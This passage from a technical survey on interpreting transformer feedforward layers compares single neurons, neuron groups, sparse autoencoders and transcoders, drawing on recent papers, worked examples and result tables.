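An analyst can still fit a quadratic to the layer over a range of inputs. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive formulas for the quadratic with the smallest average squared error when the inputs follow a normal distribution, and these cover ReLU, GELU and gated layers. For a single neuron $\text{ReLU}(z)$, with $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best fit is

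$$\text{ReLU}(z)\approx 0.20 + 0.50\,z + 0.20\,z^2 .$$

The interactions in the fit come from the $z^2$ term. If $z=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, the fit gives an interaction of 0.20 at $x_1=x_2=1$, where the true value is 0, and $-0.20$ at $x_1=1$, $x_2=-1$, where the true value is $-0.71$. The fit also depends on the distribution of $z$. If the mean of $z$ is 3 instead of 0, the neuron is almost always on and the coefficient of $z^2$ falls to 0.002.

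Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on MNIST and found that a quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs on artificial inputs with the same means and covariances as the digits. This may not be strong evidence that the network is nearly quadratic. The formula above already explains 97% of the variance of a single ReLU neuron, regardless of the neuron's role, so much of the fit may come from the shape of ReLU under normally distributed inputs.

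Belrose and Rigg's causal test is more convincing, though it concerns the linear fit. They found the input directions that mattered most to that fit and removed them from the images. Removing four of the 784 directions reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing ten reduced it nearly to chance. This shows that the linear fit identifies information the network needs, but not that the fitted pairwise interactions do. They propose applying the method to transformers but didn't test it there, and it requires a lot of computation at that scale. Even for MNIST, the exact quadratic solution was intractable, so they started from a simpler formula and adjusted it by training.

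## Single neurons and groups of neurons as units of explanation

Interaction matrices describe a bilinear layer without reference to its neurons, and sparse autoencoders replace a layer's activations with learned features. Work since late 2025 suggests that it may have been premature to abandon neurons as units of analysis, at least for explaining how a model performs one narrow task.

### The case against neurons

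A polysemantic neuron responds to several properties, so an analyst who sees that it is active can't tell which of them is present. A layer can also spread one concept over many neurons, and removing any one of them may then change so little that it seems to have no function. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) traces the observation that neurons take part in several concepts to research from 1986, and describes a recent consensus in favour of studying directions in activation space instead.

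If the argument is right, learned features should beat neurons in a direct comparison, but few researchers had run one.

### Neurons on a benchmark for learned features

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compares feedforward neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. It treats each neuron's activation as a feature's activation and the neuron's outgoing vector as the feature's direction, so that a layer can be scored as if it were an autoencoder. The researchers ran SAEBench, a suite of tests for autoencoder features, on five models of up to 9 billion parameters, and also scored neurons from models with random weights.

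The table gives average scores for the middle layers of two models. The description test has a language model summarize a feature and then predict from the summary where the feature will be active. Absorption measures how much one simple concept, such as words that start with S, splits into several features, so lower scores are better. Disentangling means removing one of two correlated properties, such as gender and profession. Isolation means editing one fact about an entity without changing the others.

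| Test | Gemma 2 2B: neurons | Autoencoder | Random neurons | Llama 3.1 8B: neurons | Autoencoder | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.837 |
| Description | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.751 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Absorption | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.002 |
| Disentangling | 0.041 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.219 | 0.053 |
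| Isolation | 0.952 | 0.985 | – | 0.955 | 0.993 | – |

The autoencoders have clearly higher average scores for descriptions and disentangling, although the researchers warn that the disentangling scores are unstable. They conclude that neurons and autoencoder features are about equally interpretable, because most differences are small compared with the variation between runs and settings. But that variation is large enough (about ±0.25 for descriptions) to hide a substantial difference.

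Neurons in the random models do nearly as well on probing and also beat the autoencoders on absorption, so good results on those tests are weak evidence that a neuron means anything. The description test separates trained from random models better. Trained neurons score 59% of the way from random neurons to autoencoder features in Llama, but only 30% in Gemma.

One of the researchers randomly chose 50 neurons, 50 autoencoder features and 50 transcoder features, and read the ten texts that most activated each one. The researcher found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the autoencoder features. Transcoders, which use a wider and sparser network to imitate a layer, did better, with no clear pattern for 23 features. Few of the neurons closely matched a transcoder feature (5.7% in the Gemma layer), so transcoders don't simply rediscover the neurons.

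### Finding the neurons behind a behaviour

A neuron that is hard to label may still have a clear role in a particular computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, look for such roles with a gradient method called relevance patching (RelP). RelP starts with two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and a number $m$ to explain, which in this example is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".

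1. Run the model on both inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and record each neuron's activations $v(x)$ and $v(x')$.
2. Make the computation on $x$ linear by freezing the attention weights, the divisors in normalization and the factor $\sigma(g)$ in each SiLU.
3. Compute the gradient of $m$ with respect to each neuron in this linear version. Halve the gradient along each branch wherever a gated layer multiplies two projections.
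4. Score each neuron by $\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\partial m/\partial v$, averaged over many pairs of inputs.
5. Keep the neurons with the highest scores and test them in the original model, with nothing frozen.

Golden's frozen-gate maps require choosing which factor of a SwiGLU neuron to freeze, and the halving avoids that choice. In the earlier two-token example, where the activation was 0.73, letting both factors vary gives each token a credit of 0.73, or twice the activation in total. Halving the credits gives 0.37 each, close to the 0.40 and 0.33 from integrated gradients. RelP also takes only one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. However, RelP gives no credit to a neuron that acts only by changing where a later head attends.

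The test in step 5 sets every neuron outside the chosen circuit to its average activation and measures how much of the preference for the right verb survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{no neurons})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{no neurons})} ,$$

where "no neurons" means that all of them are at their averages. A good circuit scores close to 1. Averaging the circuit and leaving everything else alone should bring the same ratio close to 0.

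Arora and colleagues found that roughly 100 of the 459,000 or so neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 brought both scores close to perfect. The sentences included distracting nouns, as in "The secretaries near the cars". However, the averages come from sentences built on the same templates, so they preserve whatever the sentences share, presumably including the information that a verb comes next. The circuit explains the choice between singular and plural, a small part of what the model has to do.

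### How neuron circuits compare with autoencoder circuits

Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because of a poor baseline. Researchers had treated the coordinates of the layer's output as the "neurons", but these are residual stream coordinates, which have no special status. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead, circuits became about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features, but RelP closed that gap.

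The autoencoders in this comparison had 32,768 features per layer, more than twice the model's 14,336 neurons per layer. Their circuits could also include an error term for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. On the benchmark above, the Llama autoencoder accounted for only 59% of the variance in the layer's output. A neuron circuit has no error term because the neurons are part of the layer itself.

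*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) cites autoencoder circuits of fewer than 250 nodes for the same task in two other models, a count similar to the 200 neurons in Llama. The paper's own circuit, in Pythia-1B, has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject amplify its grammatical number, the head carries the number forward, and eight neurons at the end of the phrase adjust the verbs' scores. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing them with activations from the sentence whose subject had the opposite number moved the preference 83% as far as changing the subject itself did. The researchers chose the neurons partly by hand, and other paths through the model carry some of the signal.

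The same study found that a neuron's role can change during training. Pythia-1B was good at agreement after about 2% of its training, but many of the relevant neurons later switched from one attention head to another. The number of neurons needed also tended to fall as training went on, while accuracy hardly changed.

### From Dallas to Austin

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced this inference in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had no second input to compare with, so they multiplied each neuron's gradient by its full activation, taking $m$ to be the total score of the five most likely next tokens. They found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of that total. Using automatically generated descriptions, they picked 23 of these and sorted them into six clusters, labelled "Dallas",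 "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found the same six groups in a different model, using a kind of transcoder.

The researchers then multiplied each cluster's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Rescaling five of the six clusters changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their labels. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling the "state" cluster didn't change the top answer. In a separate test on 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could flip the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

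This is good evidence that some neurons carry recognizable steps of the reasoning, but weaker evidence that an analyst can read the whole circuit. The 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them for their meaningful descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Groups of neurons that are active together

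If a layer spreads a concept over several neurons, an analyst can look for the group instead. Shafran and colleagues do this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorization. They record the activations of a layer's neurons on $n$ tokens as the columns of a matrix $A$, and look for two smaller matrices such that

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0 .$$

Each of the $k$ columns of $Z$ is a group, with a positive or negative weight for each neuron. Each column of $Y$ gives the nonnegative amount of every group at one token. The algorithm improves $Z$ and $Y$ in turn and keeps only the largest weights in each group. Multiplying a group by the layer's outgoing weights gives its direction in the residual stream.

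Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations $(2,1,0)$ on "Saturday" and $(2,0,1)$ on "Monday". With $k=2$ groups, the groups can be these two vectors, one for each day. With $k=3$, they can be $(2,0,0)$, which both days share, and $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which are specific to Saturday and Monday. Both factorizations are exact, so the activations alone can't determine which groups are correct. The groups are constructed structure, even though they consist of the model's own neurons.

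Shafran and colleagues found a similar arrangement in GPT-2 Large. The neuron groups for the seven days of the week shared a core, and each group also had some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Sunday raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six. Thursday's neurons, however, also raised "Wednesday" slightly, and Tuesday's raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5, although they lowered every other day by at least 2.2.

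They also compared 100 groups per layer with autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They amplified each group or feature while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model then rated the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The groups beat the autoencoder features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples.

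The groups' advantage over public autoencoders may come partly from how the features were chosen. Shafran and colleagues drew 100 at random from each large dictionary, and these may be much narrower than the 100 patterns that best summarize a dataset. But the groups also beat autoencoders with only 100 features, trained on the same data. The largest $k$ they tried was 400, so we don't yet know whether the method works with thousands of groups.

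### An affinity between neurons in different layers

Neurons in later layers read what earlier neurons have added to the residual stream. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, use this to define an affinity between two neurons. If an earlier neuron $s$ has outgoing vector $V_s$ and activation $c_s$ (after normalization), it contributes $c_s\,(K_i\cdot V_s)$ to the score of a later neuron $i$. Their affinity is the variance of that contribution over a sample of text:

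$$R_{s\to i} = (K_i\cdot V_s)^2\,\text{Var}(c_s) .$$

The affinity $R_{s\to i}$ is high when the earlier neuron's output points along or against the later neuron's incoming weights and its activation varies a lot. The same formula applies to each coordinate of an attention layer's output. Unlike an attention weight, $R_{s\to i}$ is one number for a whole sample of text. It is also constructed for the analysis, because the later neuron receives only the sum of all contributions. Two earlier neurons whose contributions always cancel would both get high affinities, although together they have no effect.

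To test the affinities, Knittel and Pfister kept only the highest-ranked inputs to each neuron and replaced the rest with their averages. Keeping 5% was usually enough to predict whether the neuron would be active. In most layers of the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models they studied, a randomly chosen active case ranked above an inactive one more than 90% of the time. With randomly chosen inputs, the rate was 70% to 86% even when they kept a quarter of them. When they restricted every layer at once, but only moderately, the models still predicted text almost as well as before. As they kept fewer inputs, predictions began to worsen faster between 10% and 5% in the two smallest GPT-2 models, but already between 25% and 15% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has gated layers.

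These percentages can be misleading because the totals are so large. A neuron halfway up GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the study, has about 192,000 upstream inputs, so 5% of them is 9,600. Many of those are inactive on any given text, but the full list is far too long to read. The affinities are more useful as a shortlist for someone already studying a particular neuron and behaviour.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

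*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) explains both which neurons matter for a behaviour and what they compute. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model first adds six and eight to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered with the predicted sum, sometimes with that sum plus 100, and never with a month.

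The model does the addition in the feedforward layer of layer 18, at the last token. To find the neurons responsible, the group trained a search procedure to locate a small subspace of the residual stream that controls the answer. They then selected neurons whose outgoing vectors lay substantially in that subspace. For ordinary addition, this gave 28 of 14,336 neurons. Nearly all the neurons they found in the same way for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

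Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. Together, the two results are stronger evidence than the first alone, because a neuron can be necessary for a task without doing the specific work the analyst attributes to it.

The neurons represent the sum by its position on several circles. On a circle of period 10, positions repeat every ten numbers, so 14 is at 4. It is also at 4 on a circle of period 5, and at 0 on a circle of period 2. The 28 neurons form separate clusters that write to circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each cluster, the neurons' outgoing vectors add up to a vector that points to the answer's position on that circle.

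Gated neurons are well suited to this because they multiply. To add two positions on a circle, the layer has to add two angles, and

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

expresses the result through products of one number's coordinates with the other's. On the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons do read one number through the gate and the other through the up projection. In one period-5 neuron, the gate responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the up value responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The identity is only an idealization, though. On ordinary sums, every neuron reads both numbers through both projections.

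Some of these neurons would be easy to mistake for polysemantic ones. One responds to June, 06:00 and 16:00, which seem unrelated but correspond to 6 and 16, the same point on a circle of period 10. Two others track whether the sum is odd or even. Zeroing only those two shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not explain how it converts 14 to February. They also suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, because most errors with only the 28 neurons active were on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons may have other functions in text without arithmetic.

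### Weak and middling activations

Labels based on a neuron's strongest activations, like those of Geva and colleagues, may not fit its weak ones, which are far more common. The benchmark study, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, provides indirect evidence that strong activations are easier to describe than weak ones. When each layer kept only its ten most active neurons at each token, description scores rose from 0.710 to 0.772 in Gemma and from 0.751 to 0.807 in Llama, nearly the level of the autoencoders.

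But the ten neurons accounted for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama. Probing accuracy also fell, by 0.06 and 0.04, so the discarded activations carried information. A label that covers only a neuron's strongest responses misses part of what the neuron contributes.

Knittel and Pfister found contrary evidence. When they replaced every upstream activation outside the top 5% of its layer with a typical inactive value, they could still predict about equally well which neurons in the middle layer would be active. This is compatible with the benchmark results, because 5% of a layer is hundreds of neurons, not ten. However, the test could miss weak signals that change how strongly a neuron responds without changing whether it is active.

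For narrow tasks, an analyst can avoid the problem by not relying on top activations. Feucht and colleagues mapped each neuron's activation for every combination of month and offset, including the weak and negative ones, and their ablations removed the whole activation whatever its size. The problem is much harder to avoid for ordinary text, where hundreds of neurons are active at each token and nobody has a comparable map of what they do.

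## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders replace a layer's neurons with a much larger set of learned features, only a few dozen of which are active at a time. Researchers train both after training the model, and hope that each feature will stand for one property.

### Two training objectives

A sparse autoencoder receives an activation vector $y$, such as a feedforward layer's output, and tries to rebuild it from a few active features:

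$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,y + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each feature has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give the training losses for two standard versions:

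$$\text{ReLU:}\;\; \lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|, \qquad\qquad \text{Top-K:}\;\; \lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2 .$$

In the ReLU version, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of activity. The Top-K version needs no penalty, because it keeps only the $K$ highest scores and sets the others to zero.

A transcoder has the same shape but receives the layer's input $x$ and predicts the layer's output:

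$$\lVert \text{FF}(x)-\hat y\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|, \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

A sparse autoencoder can also use Top-K in place of the sparsity penalty. It re-expresses a vector that the layer has already computed, so it doesn't explain how the layer computed it. A transcoder imitates the layer's computation by predicting its output from its input. The usual measure of error for both is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a network that always predicts the average output.

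A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the right features. Suppose a layer can add two perpendicular unit vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, each at strength 1, and $v_2$ appears only with $v_1$. The output is then either $v_1$ or $v_1+v_2$. An autoencoder with one feature for each vector reconstructs both outputs perfectly, but so does an autoencoder with one feature for $v_1$ and another for the sum. If decoder directions have length one, the activity penalty for the output $v_1+v_2$ is 2 with the true features and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ with the composite one, so training favors the wrong dictionary. A transcoder can't learn the composite feature as easily, because it would have to switch off the $v_1$ feature whenever $v_2$ appears, using only the layer's input, where an inactive neuron's score can be negative by any amount.

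Some concepts can't have a feature of their own in any dictionary. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a single ReLU feature to pick out a concept exactly, a flat boundary must separate the concept's examples from all the others. Suppose there are examples at 1, 2 and 3 on a line. No single feature can be active only at 2, though two features can be active together only there. If the concept covers 1 and 3 but not 2, even requiring several features to be active at once can't pick it out. The theorem covers only what a dictionary could represent, and training may not find even the features that are possible.

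### From one feature to the next

With an autoencoder on each side of a feedforward layer, the layer's nonlinearity lies between the two sets of features. A small change in an input feature with decoder direction $d_i$ changes the score of an output feature with encoder direction $e_j$ by $e_j^{\top}J(x)\,d_i$ per unit, where $J(x)$ is the layer's Jacobian. The Jacobian depends on the input, so an analyst has to recalculate this effect at every token.

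A transcoder takes the place of the layer, which removes this Jacobian. Its features write straight into the residual stream, and the encoders of later transcoders read from it. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and decoder direction $d_s$, and feature $t$ in a later layer has encoder direction $e_t$, the direct attribution from $s$ to $t$ at the same token is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t).$$

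The activation changes from text to text, but the product of the two directions depends only on the weights. Knittel and Pfister used the same kind of product to link neurons in different layers.

As an example, take a two-dimensional stream without normalization and a target feature whose encoder direction is $(1,-0.5)$.

| Source | Activation | Vector per unit of activation | Product with encoder | Attribution |
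|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature $s$ | 1.5 | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Feature $u$ | 1.0 | (0, 2) | −1.0 | −1.00 |
| Token embedding | – | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Transcoder error | – | (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.4 | −0.40 |

The attributions add up to 1.10, the target's score. Without feature $s$, the score would be $-1.15$ and the target would be inactive. This prediction includes only the direct effect of $s$ on the target. If $s$ also feeds $u$, removing $s$ changes $u$ as well.

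A feature at an earlier token can reach the target through attention. If a head gives the earlier token a weight of 0.4 and copies its vector unchanged, $s$ contributes $0.4\times2.25=0.90$ by that route. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, cover both routes with one formula, $a_s\,d_s^{\top}J\,e_t$. Here $J$ is the derivative of the residual stream between the two features, with all attention weights and normalization factors frozen at their values for the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that the resulting values are exact only if those quantities stay fixed. As with RelP, a feature that only redirects a head's attention gets no credit.

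### Attribution graphs and cross-layer transcoders

An attribution graph collects these values for a single prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features at each layer and token, and the model's scores for the next token. The analyst removes weak edges, labels the remaining features using the texts that activate them most, and merges features with similar labels.

A transcoder only approximates its layer, so Yang and colleagues add an error node equal to $\text{FF}(x)-\hat y$, the part of the output that the transcoder missed. The graph then accounts exactly for the model's output on that prompt. But nothing in the graph explains where the error came from, so an analyst can't trace influence back past an error node. The replacement score measures the fraction of influence on the output that an analyst can trace back to the input tokens without ending at an error node. For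 nine public transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski report median scores between 0.40 and 0.66, so a third or more of the influence typically remains unexplained.

Despite these gaps, a graph can suggest testable hypotheses. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen 3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the graph showed features for "accountant" that were active before the article and fed features for "a" and "an". Setting such planning features to zero lowered the probability of "an". In sentences that a model had got wrong, multiplying the planning features by five raised that probability, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not. The effects became much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, which supports the hypothesis that the planning features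 act partly through the article features. The effects were almost zero when the correct article was the more common "a". The planning features also carried only a small share of the graph's total influence.

Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on a version of Gemma 3 4B in which transcoders had replaced the feedforward layers, and judged the results qualitatively. Such interventions show how the replacement model works, but they would not reveal if it reached the right answer by a different route from the original model.

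Graphs from per-layer transcoders can be long, because several layers in a row may strengthen the same feature. Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, let one feature write to its own layer and to every later one. The prediction for the feedforward output of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y_{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, z_{\ell'} ,$$

leaving out the bias. Researchers train all the layers together. One cross-layer feature can then stand for a whole chain of similar features, which makes the graph shorter but increases the risk of skipping steps that the model really takes.

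### A sparse table inside one layer

An analyst who prefers to keep the real layer can still look for a simple relation between its inputs and outputs. In 2025, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues proposed Jacobian sparse autoencoders for this purpose. They train one autoencoder on the layer's input and another on its output, and add a penalty on the table that links the two sets of features:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,j}|T_{ij}|, \qquad T_{ij} = \frac{\partial z^{\text{out}}_j}{\partial z^{\text{in}}_i} .$$

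The derivative of output feature $j$ with respect to input feature $i$ passes through the decoder direction of $i$, the layer and the encoder of $j$. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features each would give about a billion such derivatives. With Top-K and 32 active features on each side, only 1,024 of them can be nonzero at any one token, which makes the penalty practical to compute.

The two-neuron ReLU layer of the three-token example shows what the penalty does. Its incoming weights are $(2,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, its outgoing vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and both neurons are active. If the input and output features lie along the coordinate axes, the table is

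$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so every input feature affects every output feature. If the input features lie along $(1,-1)$ and $(1,2)$ instead, each affects only one output feature. With directions of length one, the sum of the absolute entries falls from 5 to about 3.5. The new input features are simply the directions that change one neuron and leave the other alone, so in this small case the sparse table rediscovers the neurons.

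Farnik and colleagues found that, in language models, the penalty made the tables much sparser and preserved the model's performance about as well as ordinary autoencoders did. Trained models also gave sparser tables than models with random weights, so the sparsity doesn't come only from the method. Each entry still describes only the effect of a small change around one input, and the table depends on two learned dictionaries, either of which could contain the wrong features.

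### A language model with known features

A dictionary is hard to check when nobody knows which features the model uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, addressed this by training a model whose features are known in advance. It has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and its training data was simple children's stories. Each feedforward layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each token, so the layer's output is a sum of at most eight known value vectors.

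The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. On a description test like the one in SAEBench, where guessing would give 50%, they scored 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7% for an ordinary model of the same width. For 14 of 15 further prompts, circuits of at most 50 neurons kept 95% of the probability that the model gave its predicted word.

The researchers then trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer. Both had 8,192 features and kept eight active, the same as the layer itself. They scored each dictionary by finding the learned direction closest to each true value vector and averaging the cosine similarities.

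| | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Final error, normalized | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average match to the true value vectors | 0.465 | 0.709 |

The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and its match to the true vectors was 52.6% better. Random directions would score about 0.24 on the match, because at least one of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions will partly match any given vector by chance. Measured from that baseline, the transcoder's score was about twice the autoencoder's.

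The conditions should have suited the autoencoder, because it receives the vector it has to reproduce and a dictionary of the true value vectors would fit its assumptions exactly. It didn't find that dictionary, which shows that sparse reconstruction of a layer's output isn't enough to identify the vectors the layer used. Korznikov and colleagues also checked whether the transcoder did better only because its design matched the layer's. They repeated the comparison with four or sixteen active features and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, using three random seeds each time. The transcoder's match to the value vectors was at least 1.5 times the autoencoder's in every configuration.

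Even so, a cosine similarity of 0.709 still leaves an angle of about 45 degrees between the transcoder's vectors and the true ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar problem when they trained a gated layer to imitate one in Gemma 3 4B. Although the imitation had the same design and number of neurons, only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close counterpart in it.

The Sparse Transformer is also a small model that Korznikov and colleagues designed to have sparse features. Tests on it show which method finds such features when they exist, but not whether the layers of ordinary models have them.

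In a further experiment on why ordinary neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. By their measure, 80% of each sparse neuron's activity corresponded to about 20 dense neurons, and 80% of each dense neuron's activity corresponded to about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four unrelated roles, including predicting body parts after "own" and predicting verbs after "they". The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairings. The experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons in the way superposition is thought to, though an ordinary model learns from text and has no sparse layer to copy.

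### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons of the layers the transcoders imitate. If a layer's neurons were thoroughly mixed, the features should look nothing like them. A feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder direction matches one of a neuron's effective input directions and its decoder direction matches the same neuron's outgoing vector. Both cosine similarities must exceed a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis.

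Neuron features were a small part of most dictionaries but a large part of the active features. In the second half of each model, at the stricter threshold, they made up between 4% and 31% of the dictionary and between 14% and 59% of active features. They were more than half of active features in seven of the 13 transcoders. At the looser threshold, two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, their share of active features rose from 58% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 83% in the model with 27 billion. Their share of the dictionary also grew, and the researchers suggest this is because larger models have more neurons, while the transcoders in this family all have about 262,000 features.

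The overlap was smaller in early layers. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at most 33% of the nodes in the first third of a model and about 38% or more in the last third. A neuron feature isn't an exact copy of its neuron. In one Gemma layer, the typical neuron feature was active only a third as often as its neuron, so it may be a cleaner version that leaves out some of the neuron's weaker responses.

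Neuron features also appeared in computations that other researchers had already explained. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same small subspace in a transcoder with 131,072 features for the same layer, and subtracted these features' contributions from the layer's output.

| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
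|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features most like neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

The features therefore account for most of the neurons' effect. Removing the 24 less similar features alone did nothing, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the other 63 reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%, so they seem to matter once the others are gone. Redundancy between the two groups would explain both results.

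### Derivatives, seeds and starting points

Shabalin and Piotrowski also asked whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input as the layer does. A transcoder's Jacobian at a given token is $\sum_f d_f e_f^{\top}$ over its active features. They flattened this matrix and the layer's own Jacobian into vectors and computed their cosine similarity, which they call Jacobian alignment. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone and about 0.05 for all the other features.

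Part of this result follows from the definitions. The layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, so features that resemble active neurons must align with it. A few dozen features also can't reproduce a matrix with contributions from thousands of neurons. The figure of 0.05 is more informative, because combinations of neurons could have matched the Jacobian too. And when the researchers kept only the layer's strongest neurons, in the same number as the active features, the neurons' alignment in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

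Another test was to train the same transcoder twice with different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose had already shown that sparse autoencoders trained this way learn mostly different features. The table gives the results for Top-K transcoders on the same Gemma layer. A feature counts as recurring if both its directions have a close match in the other run.

| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Neuron features | Both |
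|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

The share of features that recur falls from 30% in the smallest transcoder to about 2% in the largest. In the smallest, more than three quarters of the recurring features are neuron features. The number of recurring features levels off near 20,480, which is the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Making the dictionary thirty times larger added only about 12,000 recurring features.

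But the pattern depends on how the transcoder is built. JumpReLU transcoders keep every feature whose score exceeds a learned threshold. One JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 that recurred and only 13,000 neuron features. So at least 80% of its recurring features did not match any single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what these features are. Most of the public transcoders in their survey use JumpReLU, so this is a serious exception to the claim that neuron features are the only reliable ones.

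A feature that does not recur may still describe something real. For example, two runs could divide a continuous property, such as a character's position in a line of text, at different points. Shabalin and Piotrowski raise this possibility but do not investigate it.

The features a transcoder learns also depend on where training starts. In a Top-K transcoder, features that didn't match neurons stayed fairly close to their random initial directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while the median for neuron features was near zero. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features moved away from their initial directions. Starting the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share of features whose encoder resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. Very different dictionaries can therefore fit a layer about equally well, and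 the training loss doesn't show which, if any, is faithful.

### What transcoders add to neurons

Transcoders improve on the layer's own neurons in some tests but not in others. Shabalin and Piotrowski built two kinds of sparse replacement for whole models, one using transcoders and the other keeping only the most active neurons at each token. They compared each replacement's next-token predictions with the original model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

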